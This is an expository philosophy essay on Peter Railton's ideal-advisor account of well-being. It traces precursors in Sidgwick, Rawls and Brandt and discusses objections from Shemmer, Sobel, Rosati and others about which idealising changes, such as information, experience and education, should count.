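# Railton's idealised self: which changes count in an ideal-advisor account of well-being

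## Why define a person's good by what an improved version of them would want?

On an ideal-advisor account of well-being, a person's good is whatever an idealised version of them would want for their actual self. Peter Railton gave one of the best-known versions in *Moral Realism* (1986), in which the idealised person has full information and makes no errors in reasoning about how to reach their ends.

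Well-being, also called welfare, prudential value or a person's non-moral good, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, identifies it by its everyday role, as what people seek for themselves when they look after their own interests and what they try to bring about for others when they try to benefit them. It is distinct from moral goodness, since someone who keeps a promise may act admirably and end up much worse off for it. Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, an essay first published in 1986, deliberately sets aside moral and aesthetic value to discuss a person's good alone. In *Moral Realism* he even allows that some people may be so constituted that they need rather unappetising things in order to flourish. He would rather call such things morally bad or aesthetically worthless than deny that they could be good for anyone.

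### Wanting what is bad for you

Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. On hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what would make his life happiest. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

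Ideal-advisor accounts grew out of the desire theory, which in its simplest form holds that a thing is good for a person if, and to the extent that, the person actually wants it for its own sake. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, took this idea from Hobbes and then looked for its flaws.

Sidgwick's first case is a man who wants champagne that he knows will make him sick. The man foresees the sickness but does not "fore-feel" it, so the thought of it does too little to weaken his desire. When the sickness comes, he dislikes it more than he ever wanted the drink.

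A defender of the simple theory can reply by adding up all of the man's desires over his life. His aversion to being ill outweighs his wish for champagne, so the champagne is bad for him on balance, and we can say this without idealising his desires. Sidgwick grants something like this, then considers the desired thing by itself, apart from its consequences. It may turn out to be a "Dead Sea apple", dust and ashes in the eating. In that case, there need be no competing desire that outweighs the man's desire for it. He got exactly what he wanted, but he had imagined it wrongly. Sidgwick adds that a prudent person reduces the intensity of hopeless desires, such as those for fine weather or great wealth, without coming to think the weather or the wealth any less good. He concludes that actual desire picks out only apparent good.

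### Two demands

People can be wrong about their own good, and a theory of well-being has to allow for that. But there is also a demand that a person's good be connected to their attitudes. Railton wrote that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what he would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". To suppose otherwise, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, says he has found this remark in more discussions than he can reasonably list.

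Fanciullo gives the example of Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and toxic, and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and religion are good for many people, but anyone who insists that hers are intrinsically good for her is ignoring Ann herself. Hawkins gives a milder example, a newspaper writer named Samia who writes for the money. She takes no pleasure in writing, sees no value in it, and feels depressed and drained by it. It is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for her, though it may well benefit her financially.

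Loughran, in *Three Rival Versions of Nonmoral Goodness*, calls the two demands the epistemic and the internalist intuitions. Either is easy to satisfy alone. The simple desire theory guarantees that a person's good engages her, but it leaves no room for error about what she wants for its own sake. A fixed list of goods allows for error, since Ann might be wrong about what is on it, but it may prescribe things that don't engage her. Defining her good by what she would want if she knew more is an attempt to satisfy both demands. Her own attitudes still settle the answer, and the added knowledge removes the mistakes. Railton's proviso about being rational and aware already includes this idea. Loeb (1995) described theories of this family, usually called full-information theories, as enormously popular.

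The internalist demand, also called the resonance constraint, is that a person's good must be something she could find attractive under suitable conditions. Its strength depends on the wording. In Dale Dorsey's version, a thing is good for someone only if she has the right sort of valuing attitude towards it. Fanciullo criticises this version. Infants, cats and dogs can fare well or badly, yet they do not seem able to value anything. Fanciullo also imagines a person who spends her days enjoying eating, dancing and reading but never values any of it. On a natural reading of Dorsey's wording, this enjoyment does not benefit her, and her life is no better than one spent staring blankly at a wall. Fanciullo finds this incredible and settles for a weaker requirement, that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the supposed good.

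Hawkins restricts the constraint differently, applying it to goods a person already has but not to future goods. The best choice open to someone may require her to learn new skills or change parts of herself, and she may see nothing good in it beforehand. Railton's version is stricter about future goods and more lenient about present ones, because it depends on how the person would respond under better conditions, whether or not she ever responds that way. Hawkins thinks the basic disagreement over internalism may have no resolution, because people's intuitions differ.

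One can accept the resonance constraint without accepting subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person *because of* that person's own attitudes, actual or hypothetical. Objectivism is the view that some things, usually friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whatever attitudes the person has or would have. The constraint gives only a necessary condition for something to be good for a person, and leaves open whether the person's attitudes explain the goodness or the goodness explains the attitudes. Suppose that everyone who properly understood friendship would be drawn to it. A subjectivist will hold that this attraction makes friendship good for them. Someone else can hold that they would be drawn to friendship because they would see how good it is, which also satisfies the constraint. Ideal-advisor accounts are normally classed as subjectivist because the definition includes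 hypothetical attitudes, though critics dispute this classification.

### What Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt add to the actual person

Sidgwick first replaces what a person desires with what he would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it, and supposing he thought he could get it. This covers a single good. A man's future good on the whole is what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick rejects the absence of later regret as a test of whether a man has acted for his good, because some conduct changes the desires by which the man will later judge. A man can live and die as a "contented pig", with no regrets, when he might have been something better, and we think his life is worse for it.

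The additions are foresight and imagination, and Sidgwick held that they bring in no judgement of value, because the ideal element is a matter of actual or hypothetical fact. Since this idealisation adds so little, its result depends heavily on the desires the man has at the moment of the test. It protects someone whose desires have not yet degraded, but a man who already wants only the pig's life might foresee every alternative perfectly and still choose that life. Sidgwick thought it closer to common sense to treat the desire for one's good on the whole as having authority, and so to define that good by what one would desire if one's desires were "in harmony with reason", which is a much larger addition than foresight.

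In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) applied Sidgwick's formula to whole plans of life. On his account, a person's good depends on which plan is rational for that person, and Rawls identifies this plan in two steps. The first step rules out some plans using simple principles: taking the most effective means to an end, preferring a plan that achieves everything another does and more, and preferring the plan more likely to succeed. Usually several plans remain, and the rational one is the plan the person would choose with "deliberative rationality", after careful reflection and in full awareness of the relevant facts.

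Rawls's deliberator has accurate and complete knowledge of his situation and makes no errors of reasoning. He is not mistaken about what he really wants, can consistently rank any two plans (or judge them equal), and can stick to a plan he has chosen. He can also examine where his desires came from. An aversion picked up in childhood may rest on an accidental association that he was too inexperienced to correct, and an unusually urgent want may be an overreaction to earlier deprivation or anxiety. Once he knows this, the aversion or want may fade. But Rawls does not disqualify a desire for its history alone, and considers it perfectly rational if it fits into a rational plan and enhances it.

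Rawls acknowledges drawing on Richard Brandt for these points about the origins of desire. Brandt later built a whole theory around the criticism of desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He tests desires by a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that the name is misleading because Brandt keeps only one ingredient of actual therapy. The person repeatedly confronts a desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt proposed that philosophers could then talk about what a person rationally desires instead of what is good. In one of his examples, which Velleman discusses in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), a Harvard professor weighing an offer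 of a job in Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

Brandt's process excludes the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, external reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Each of these could bring in somebody else's values, and Brandt wants only facts and logic to change the person's desires. He therefore idealises the actual person only by exposing them to the truth, vividly and at the right times.

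The restriction has a drawback, which Brandt saw and accepted. A person may have learned some desires so firmly at an early age that no amount of information will change them, and by Brandt's definition those desires are rational. Sennett's examples are the compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and the alcoholic who goes on drinking after he has lost his family, his job and his friends. One could answer that they have not really taken in the facts, but Sennett regards that as speculation at best, and it does seem to save the theory by stipulation. The examples are a weaker objection to Railton's version, which defines a person's good by what his informed self would want his actual self to want. An alcoholic who still craves drink after learning all the facts may want very much to be rid of the craving.

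### Which improvements?

Of all these additions, information is the easiest to defend. Loughran observes that the question "why should I seek information about my options?" has little force, because people are already inclined to want such information. He contrasts it with the question of why one should let one's community form one to maturity, which can express a real doubt. Education, upbringing and a stronger sense of one's own worth seem closer to the second case, since somebody has to decide what sort of education and how strong a sense of worth. Yet the contented pig and the early-learned craving suggest that information may not be enough, because the problem in those cases seems to lie partly in how the person acquired the desires and how little he can do about them.

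Autonomy is the capacity to form, examine and revise one's values and to act on values that are one's own. A person can be very good at examining her values even though others drilled them into her, and she can live by values that are wholly her own without ever having examined them.

If a theorist improves only a person's knowledge, she may be no more autonomous than before, and her advisor may be someone who knows everything but still wants what her upbringing taught her to want. A theorist who goes further has to choose which of many possible changes count as improvements, and justify that choice without simply assuming what is good for her.

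## How does Railton's idealised self determine what is good for someone?

Railton builds his idealised self to correct people's wants. He calls a person's wants and desires, conscious or unconscious, *subjective interests*, and compares them to tastes. When someone finds sugar sweet, it produces a certain sensation in him in ordinary circumstances. Similarly, when he has a subjective interest in something, it arouses a positive attitude or inclination in him in ordinary circumstances, whether or not he notices.

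Sweetness is a standard example of a secondary quality, a power to produce some response in a perceiver. Sugar's power to taste sweet depends on facts about the sugar, the taster's body and the setting. Railton calls the whole set of these facts the *reduction basis* of the secondary quality. A want also has a reduction basis, which consists of the facts about the person, the object and the surroundings that explain why this person wants this thing here.

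So every want has an objective basis. But that basis cannot yet serve as an account of the person's good, because foolish wants have one as much as sensible ones do. Suppose a man's constitution makes him want something he would wish he had never sought if he had known more about it. That fact about his constitution is no reason for him to pursue it. In Railton's terms, actual wants have too little normative force, meaning that a person's wanting something is not enough to make it desirable for him.

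### What A+ has and what he lacks

Railton's remedy is to take the actual person, A, and improve him. In *Moral Realism* he gives A:

- unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers
- full factual and nomological information (that is, information about particular facts and about the laws that govern them) concerning his physical and psychological constitution, capacities, circumstances, history, "and so on"
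- instrumental rationality without any defect, so that he never fails to choose good means to his ends

Railton's idealised self, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment. His imaginative powers presumably keep him from failing like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, who knew he would be sick but could not vividly imagine the sickness.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, uses the shorter formula from Railton's *Facts and values*, which requires only that the idealised self have full and vivid information and make no cognitive errors or slips of instrumental rationality. *Moral Realism* also gives the idealised self unlimited powers. The difference could matter, because someone might reason flawlessly and still have too little imagination to picture a life unlike their own.

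Railton does not mention giving A+ an education, a different upbringing, emotional maturity, more self-respect or greater autonomy. He also does not say that A+ cares about A, or that A+ has lived any of the lives open to A, though A+ may not be able to know what those lives are like without living them.

Railton expects A+'s desires to differ from A's. In a footnote on whether the idea of A+ is definite enough, he observes that we often know how someone's desires would change if his beliefs changed a little. A large change in belief could be made up of many small ones. If their order makes no difference, which he admits is a big "if", we might extrapolate all the way to A+. He adds that people whose desires differ markedly, for instance about careers, usually differ markedly in their beliefs too. Specifying all of A+'s beliefs might therefore largely determine what A+ wants. Railton suggests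 that with a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together, we could drop the imaginary A+ and work from facts about A.

It is less clear whether new information may change what A+ wants for its own sake, or only what he wants as a means. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, discusses this question. The blogger assumed that A+ keeps all of A's ultimate desires, and asked why the account then needs A+. If A+ only knows more and calculates better, one could say directly that A's good is whatever would best fulfil A's ultimate desires. A commenter replied that a large amount of new information might change someone's ultimate desires. The blogger reported that Railton had said much the same when asked.

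This answer fits the footnote, which describes desires changing with beliefs and makes no exception for ultimate ones. But the blogger found it unsatisfying. If people were made so that learning every fact about snails would give them an ultimate desire to count blades of grass, that desire would be a natural but not a rational consequence of the information, and it is hard to see why it should determine what is good for anyone. The commenter suggested that A+ would also know that this desire had an odd origin, and might form other desires that overrode it. That may well be true of grass-counting, but it depends on A+ already having a desire not to be motivated in odd ways.

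### Lonnie's glass of milk

Railton asks what A+ would want his non-idealised self, A, to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and feel better, and he craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which people often cannot tell by introspection. Lonnie+, his idealised self, knows about the dehydration. He knows that milk is hard to digest and would make both the stomach and the dehydration worse, while plenty of clear fluid would quickly make Lonnie better and even ease his homesickness. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluid, and what would happen if the dehydration continued. Knowing all this, Lonnie+ might desire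 that, if he were in Lonnie's place, he would want clear liquids rather than milk, or at least that he would drink them even if the idea did not appeal to him.

The phrase "were he to find himself" in Lonnie's condition must be read as describing a situation that Lonnie+ considers while he is fully informed. His preference is about what to want in that situation, where he would not be fully informed. If he really took Lonnie's place, with Lonnie's ignorance and craving, he would simply want the milk. Someone who sets an alarm at night has the same kind of preference. He wants his sleepy self to get up, though he knows he will then want to stay in bed.

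A's *objectified subjective interest* is what A+ would want A to want. It too has a reduction basis, which in Lonnie's case includes his current tastes, his ability to acquire certain new ones, the effects of further dehydration, and the available drinks and what they would do to him. Railton says that Lonnie has an *objective interest* in clear liquids in virtue of these facts. The facts, rather than the wish of Lonnie+, make it true that clear liquids are in his interest.

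Railton compares this to radioactive decay. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. If there are objective probabilities, he assigns one fifth because the physical facts give the event that probability, and his assigning it does not explain why the probability is one fifth. Similarly, Lonnie's objective interest explains why Lonnie+ would want him to drink clear liquids, but what Lonnie+ would want does not explain why drinking them is in Lonnie's interest. Railton relies on this order of explanation in claiming to be a realist about value.

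This raises the question of why A+ is needed, which the blogger asked for a different reason. Plausibly, A+ picks out the relevant facts. Many things are true of Lonnie, including his shoe size and his dehydration, but the reduction basis contains only the facts A+ would use in deciding what to want in Lonnie's place.

Railton concludes that something is non-morally good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of A. More precisely, it is good for A at a given time if the reduction basis of that interest exists at that time. It is intrinsically good for A if it is in A's objective interest without reference to any other objective interest of his. Clear liquids are presumably good for Lonnie only as a means to something like health. A+'s views also produce a ranking, so A's actual wants can be closer to or further from what is best for him. A+ can see a point in something's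 favour without favouring it on balance, and Railton uses this to distinguish *a* good for A from *the* good for A.

Railton thinks this definition keeps the right link between a person's good and his motives. Suppose someone wants a thing but wonders whether it is really good for him, because he feels he knows too little about it or suspects that a few striking features have captivated him. If he learned that, when fully informed and rational, he would still want his actual self to want it, the worry would presumably fade. If he learned the opposite, the worry would grow. He might still want the thing, but a vivid conviction that full reflection did not support the desire would presumably count with him against acting on it. Railton grants that logic may not demand this response and that it may be "merely psychological". He accepts this because such psychological facts are basic in naturalistic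 theories of value.

### Learning from a bottle of 7-Up

Lonnie has no access to Lonnie+, but he can still learn something about his interests from experience. In Railton's story he gives in to his craving for milk and feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and drinks some. Within a few hours his mood improves, and by the next morning he feels much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he has some tendency to look for 7-Up or, failing that, a local lime soda or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After enough trips, he wants clear liquids when he feels this way and has an aversion to milk.

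Railton calls this process the *wants/interests mechanism*. By trial and error, people tend to keep the wants that they can satisfy and that turn out well when satisfied. Lonnie's desires move closer to his interests even though he never reasons his way to the truth about dehydration. He may not know why he has come to want clear drinks, and may even be superstitious about 7-Up. The mechanism also explains why Tad, a traveller in the same state who wants clear liquids from the start, drinks them and perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Tad's wants fitted his interests better, whether through luck or because he knew the standard treatment. Believing that his wants fitted his interests would not help Lonnie, since the milk would still make him ill.

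Railton's general argument for the mechanism is evolutionary. Humans depend more on wants than on instincts, and they would not have lasted long if experience had no tendency to bring their wants into line with their essential interests. He says this argument has a "breezy plausibility", like the argument that human eyes should be able to detect things the size of our predators and prey. He extends the mechanism beyond bodily needs. For example, a student who thinks he is cut out for mathematics takes courses in mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer a career in philosophy, which suits him better. Railton cautiously predicts from this, among other things, that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than others can, and will get better at it with experience.

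But Railton acknowledges that the mechanism can fail badly, because the flexibility that lets people adapt their wants also lets those wants drift arbitrarily far from their interests. Someone may never have the experience that would reveal the mismatch, and Railton thinks it is fairly common for people to live a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. Culture helps by passing on what earlier generations learned, but it can also instil wants that are bad for the people who have them.

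Experience therefore has a large place in Railton's theory through its effect on A. The student's preferences change because he sits through the courses, whereas A+ has to get by information and imagination what the student gets by attending. As *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* points out, the mechanism tends to bring people's motives into line with how they feel about what happens to them, but the description of A+ includes no such step. Railton still expects what A+ would want in A's place to correlate well with what would let A experience well-being or escape distress, since such things matter greatly to people even on reflection. This prediction is reasonable in Lonnie's case, but less secure when the person's own feelings have adapted to a bad situation.

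### The conditional fallacy

Railton makes A+ an advisor to avoid a mistake called the conditional fallacy. A theorist commits it by defining something in terms of what would happen under certain conditions, when bringing about those conditions would change the thing being defined. Suppose we say that something is good for A if and only if A would want it for himself if he were fully informed. It may be very good for A to learn more. But A+, who is fully informed, presumably wants no more information for himself, because he knows he already has it all. So by this test, learning more would not be good for A. Railton gives this example and adds that A+ might still want to want more knowledge if he were put in the place of the less informed A.

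Idealisation can also add wants that do not suit the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self may long for a hard problem to work on, but we can infer very little from this about what would be a good life for the labourer. An advisor can allow for the labourer's lack of training, just as he can allow for A's lack of information.

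This protects the account against the simplest cases, but *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reports a harder one. Suppose A's strongest desire is that his mind should never decline, and that he should die if he ever becomes stupider than he was before. This desire is not instrumentally irrational, so A+ may share it. A+ would then want to die if he found himself in A's condition, because for him that would be a catastrophic decline. Yet A has not declined, and it is absurd to conclude that death is in A's interest.

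The trouble comes from the words "than he was before", which refer to one level of intelligence for A and a much higher one for A+. The post describes two repairs, both of which it credits to Liz Harman. We can hold the content of A's desire fixed when we idealise him, so that A+ wants only to be no stupider than A. Or we can ask A+ what he wants on the supposition that he is in A's condition and always has been, rather than what he would want if he were to *find himself* in it. A+ then uses what he knows without counting the knowledge as his own. For example, he may know that a subject is fascinating and decide that, supposing he has never heard of it, he should take a course.

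Either repair deals with this case, but neither guarantees that becoming A+ has no other effect on how he sees A. He might find A's life pitiable or dull, or not care much about it. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires he has in his own situation. He treats this as a measurement problem, since even asking people about their ordinary preferences tends to affect their answers. He thinks it calls for caution and a "perturbation theory", which would presumably correct for the disturbance, but is not sufficient ground for scepticism.

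A cold thermometer slightly cools the soup it is measuring, but we can correct the reading because we know independently how heat passes between the two. To correct A+'s advice in the same way, we would need to know which of his wishes reflect A's situation and which are side effects of becoming A+. Railton does not say how we could know this without already knowing what is good for A.

### Desires that A could not reasonably acquire

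Shemmer raises a more basic objection, that Railton never says what standard A+ should use when he forms wishes about A. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we would suspect him of a perverse wish to see A suffer rather than conclude that hard work is good for A. Requiring A+ to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent to someone means aiming at his well-being, which is what Railton set out to define. Shemmer instead requires that A+'s advice be reasonable and that the procedure in principle give a determinate answer. A+ must also respect what Shemmer calls a minimal autonomy constraint, by giving no advice that A could not even in principle reasonably accept. This constraint protects A, who receives the advice, and does not make A+ more autonomous.

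Shemmer then considers four ways to read the claim that A+ would want A to want something. On the plainest reading, A+ wants A to have the desire as things stand. Suppose A is about to drink bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, because he thinks it is gin. A+ wants him to want to leave it alone. But A has learned nothing new, so his desire to drink it could disappear only through an inexplicable psychological leap. Shemmer thinks no reasonable advisor would wish that on him unless the stakes were very high. On this reading, then, A+ could hardly ever want A to want anything different from what he already wants.

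Shemmer rejects the reply that nobody is actually going to implant the desire, and that asking about A+'s wishes is only a way of asking what would be good for A. Railton defines A's good by what A+ would want, so he cannot explain what A+ would want by appealing to A's good. Railton could still rely on his phrase "or, more generally, to seek", since A+ might want A to put the glass down without wanting him to lose the desire. But it would be strange for A to put down a drink he wants when he knows of no reason to.

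Alternatively, A+ might imagine that A has all the information A+ has, and say what he would want A to want in that case. A would then know about the lemonade, but he would also have become A+, or nearly so, and the advice would suit A+ rather than A.

A+ might instead consider what he would want A to want once A learns of this wish. This removes the psychological difficulty, because A might come to have the desire if he trusts his better-informed self. But A+ still has no standard for choosing which desires to recommend. Shemmer's preferred reading adds the standard that A+ may recommend a desire only if A could reasonably adopt it on learning that A+ wants him to. This requires that A+ could justify the change to A or to somebody A has good reason to trust.

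Shemmer thinks this reading is coherent and determinate but gives the wrong answers about what is good for people. It works if the glass contains petrol, since somebody could show A the evidence and A already wants to stay alive, but it fails when A+'s advice depends on what A+ has experienced. Suppose A has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and A+ has tried vanilla and likes it better. Vanilla is not a means to anything A already wants. If A+ appeals to A's standing desire for pleasure, he relies on a notion that desire theories were supposed to explain. If he says that A would prefer vanilla after tasting it, Shemmer answers that A does not have that preference now, and that a preference A lacks cannot make anything good for him.

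Even when A has a relevant desire, he may be unable to check what A+ tells him. A+ might claim that mango gives exactly the delight that A once got from some ice cream and wants again, but nobody could verify that the two delights feel the same. Shemmer adds that A+ goes on living and may change his mind, so advice based on A+'s own tastes would not stay fixed.

He illustrates the drawback with a man who is in the mood for an action film and goes to the latest Bond. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him want something subtler and less violent, and he has a terrible time. He would have loved a good drama, and most of us would say the drama would have been better for him. On Shemmer's reading, A+ could not reasonably have wanted the man to want the drama, because no information available beforehand would have given him a reason to change his mind.

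Shemmer's other case is a man who hates homosexuals, liberals and intellectuals, and whose hatred comes from his deepest feelings and not just from his beliefs. His fully informed self has been stuck on an island with a gay man for two weeks, has come to respect gay people, and now wants the actual man to change completely. Shemmer expects his readers to agree that the change would be good for the bigot. But if the bigot heard what his informed self wanted, he could only suppose that this other self had been bewitched or gone mad. Shemmer concludes that we must either give up the analysis or revise our ideas about well-being.

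Shemmer's conclusion depends on his demand that a justification connect A+'s experiences with A+'s advice. He says that, apart from cases of means and ends, an experience causes a preference without justifying it. Railton is willing to rely on such causes. The student who came to prefer philosophy probably could not have justified the preference before he took the courses, yet Railton counts the change as a way of learning what suited him. He could say the same about the film example. The man was already the sort of person who would hate the Bond film and love the drama that evening, and A+ can base his advice on that fact.

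The reply is less convincing for the bigot. He too would change after two weeks on an island, but two weeks in different company might have changed him in some other way, perhaps for the worse. The fact that he would react in a certain way to an experience does not show that the reaction reveals what is good for him.

### Why A+'s wish speaks for A

A+ may differ greatly from A, but his advice is for A as A actually is. Something about A must therefore explain why A+'s wishes bear on A's good when those of another well-informed person would not. The explanation is easy in Lonnie's case, because he already wants to feel better and is only mistaken about how to do so. It is harder for things that are good for their own sake.

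Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, who is also miserable in a foreign country. David wants to turn on the radio, although it offers only boring news, and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose David+ would want him to go. If David already loves music, we can see why, but the advice then depends on a motive he already had, and the account would seem not to apply to people who come to love music only after hearing it. If David feels nothing for music now and would come to love it only through being idealised, Zhuang finds it counter-intuitive that going would be good for him. Zhuang also argues that the account would be circular if only David+ could tell whether music is good for David. This argument is weaker, because David may well be constituted so as to benefit from the music even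 if no observer can find that out.

A defender of Railton could say that David may feel nothing for music and still be capable of loving it. Lonnie's reduction basis included his ability to acquire new tastes as well as the tastes he had. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* quotes a similar thought from Railton's essay *Taste and Value*, about a fool who has no desire to lead a more reflective, Socratic life. Learning about such a life could hardly engage him unless his motivations included some "potential positive sentiment" for the information to draw on.

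So A+'s advice may rest on what A could come to care about, even if A does not care about it yet. But most people could come to care about many things. With enough training, David might learn to love music, military drill, or doing as he is told. Railton limits this by giving A+ only information, imagination and the ability to reason about means, so no one trains A+ to love anything. A theorist who gives A+ more than this has to explain why the resulting wishes still belong to A.

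## How can the idealised self have experience and education it never lived through?

Some of the informed selves in Shemmer's examples had done things the actual person never did. One had eaten vanilla ice cream, and another had spent two weeks on an island with a gay man. Railton gives A+ no such experience. Yet A+ has to advise A on careers, marriages and ways of life that A has never tried, and good advice about these seems to require some experience of them.

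### Knowing about pineapple

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) mentions someone who would love the taste of pineapple. Suppose he has never eaten any. He could learn facts about it, such as how sweet and acidic it is, and that people with tastes like his nearly always enjoy it. He could also try to imagine the taste, perhaps by combining what he remembers of oranges and honey, or he could eat some.

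Each of these can occur without the others. He may correctly predict from the facts that he will love pineapple, even though he has no idea what it tastes like. He may imagine the taste vividly and get it wrong, as Sidgwick's man did with the Dead Sea apple. Someone who ate pineapple as a small child may have completely forgotten the taste, so having had an experience does not guarantee that a person now knows what it is like.

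The philosopher Frank Jackson made the gap between facts and experience famous in 1982 with the story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson held that she learns something new when she first sees red. David Lewis thought she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, but no new facts. If Jackson is right, A+ needs more than the physical facts to have full information. If Lewis is right, A+ could have all the information and still be unable to imagine some experiences, though Railton also gives him unqualified imaginative powers, which would presumably supply that ability. On either view, A+ needs something that people ordinarily get only by having the experience, and Railton stipulates that he has it.

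A lot of advice requires no such experience or education. Lonnie+ can work out from facts about Lonnie's tastes how much Lonnie would like clear liquids, without drinking any. Pineapple is also an easy case because eating it doesn't turn the man into a different sort of person, so he can compare it fairly with the oranges he ate before.

### What education changes

Education can add facts, train abilities and change what a student cares about. A student may learn when Bach wrote a particular fugue. After months of practice, she may hear four separate melodies where she used to hear a confused sound, and be able to explain why one performance is better than another. She may also come to love fugues and mind missing a concert. A single course can do all three, as it did for Railton's student who came to prefer philosophy.

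Railton gives A+ all the facts but is less clear about A+'s abilities. "Unqualified" cognitive powers must include perfect memory and calculation, but he does not say whether they include discernment, such as a trained ear or the ability to spot a bad argument. If they don't include discernment, A+ could know every fact about a fugue, including that experts admire it, and still hear only a confused sound, and so would be badly placed to decide whether A should take up the organ. If they do include it, the theorist has to say what it is to hear or argue well. Teachers disagree about this, probably more in politics or religion than in music.

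Railton does not give A+ any new concerns, although he seems to allow that information may produce them. But it is hard to train someone's abilities without affecting what they care about. For example, most people who spend years learning to hear fugues come to care about them.

Some knowledge seems to require an emotional capacity. Rosati (1995) argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that an advisor may need feelings that the actual person lacks. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her advisor must empathise with the friends to grasp the discomfort she causes them. Rosati uses this point partly to question why the person should care what such an advisor wants, but it also affects what "full information" includes. The friends' feelings are part of this person's circumstances, so A+ should know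 about them.

Railton requires A+ to have *vivid* knowledge, and it is hard to see how anyone could know another person's embarrassment vividly without feeling some of it. A cold but observant psychologist might record that the discomfort exists and how strong it is, but knowledge of that kind does not seem vivid. If vivid knowledge does require feeling, A+ needs a capacity that A lacks and Railton's list omits.

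### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill had earlier based judgements of value on experience. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If a pig or a fool disagrees, Mill wrote, it is because they "only know their own side of the question".

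Mill's judges are real people who have experienced the pleasures they compare, so Mill does not have to explain how anyone could know a pleasure without having had it. But their verdict is about people in general. Even if nearly everyone who knows both prefers poetry to darts, poetry may do very little for a particular man. Railton's account is about what is good for A, and nobody else is constituted exactly as A is.

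Mill saw that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures later give them up for lower ones. He thought they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, a capacity that in most people is "a very tender plant". He doubted that anyone who remained equally susceptible to both kinds had ever knowingly and calmly preferred the lower. A competent judge must therefore still be able to enjoy both kinds of pleasure when comparing them.

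Mill's requirement that a judge still be able to enjoy both pleasures is sensible, since a man who can no longer follow a poem can't compare it with darts. But unless Mill has evidence of the lost capacity other than the man's preference, he can use the requirement to disqualify anyone who disagrees with him. The requirement should also disqualify a scholar who can no longer enjoy darts.

A person can keep up both poetry and darts, but with some pairs of lives, living one destroys the capacity to enjoy the other. For those pairs, nobody can meet Mill's requirement.

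### Hearing about a life and living it

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole full-information approach is unworkable. According to a LessWrong summary by crazy88 and a co-author, much of his argument rests on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

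Rosati describes two lives that show the difficulty. In one, a person gives sympathetic attention to others, and in the other she is resolutely obtuse. Suppose Ruth could live either way. If she cultivates her sympathy, she will notice when a joke has hurt someone, and she will have close friends and many worries. If she stifles it, she will say what she likes, fail to notice when she hurts people, and sleep soundly.

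On the *report model*, Ruth+ learns about both lives from descriptions, which could be accurate and complete, down to how contented Ruth would feel each day. But if Ruth+ has never felt much sympathy, she has to understand a word like "closeness" through the friendships she has known, which may be little help. She can also learn that a sympathetic Ruth and an obtuse Ruth would each call their own life excellent. But each would be using standards she acquired in living that life, so comparing their ratings does little to show which life is better for Ruth. Ruth+ needs her own judgement of how good each life would be for Ruth, and if Sobel is right about lives of this kind, she cannot form one without having lived them.

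On the *experiential model*, Ruth+ lives the lives herself, perhaps one after the other, and remembers everything. Suppose she starts with the sympathetic life. When she begins the obtuse one, she remembers the remark that hurt her sister and decades of noticing how people felt. She knows what a hurt look means, so she can only pretend not to see it.

*Against utilitarianism*, gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, presents this version as a dilemma in which the agent lives either the life the actual person would live or a different one. Ruth+ can hardly live the same life, because no actual Ruth would begin it with those memories. If she lives a different life, she still hasn't sampled the one she is supposed to judge.

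Reversing the order of the lives does not help much. Ruth+ would then live the sympathetic life while remembering a long obtuse one, and might feel guilt or relief that no actual Ruth would feel. Railton's extrapolation from A to A+ requires that the order of changes make no difference. That is already doubtful for changes in belief, and very probably false when Ruth+ changes by living whole lives.

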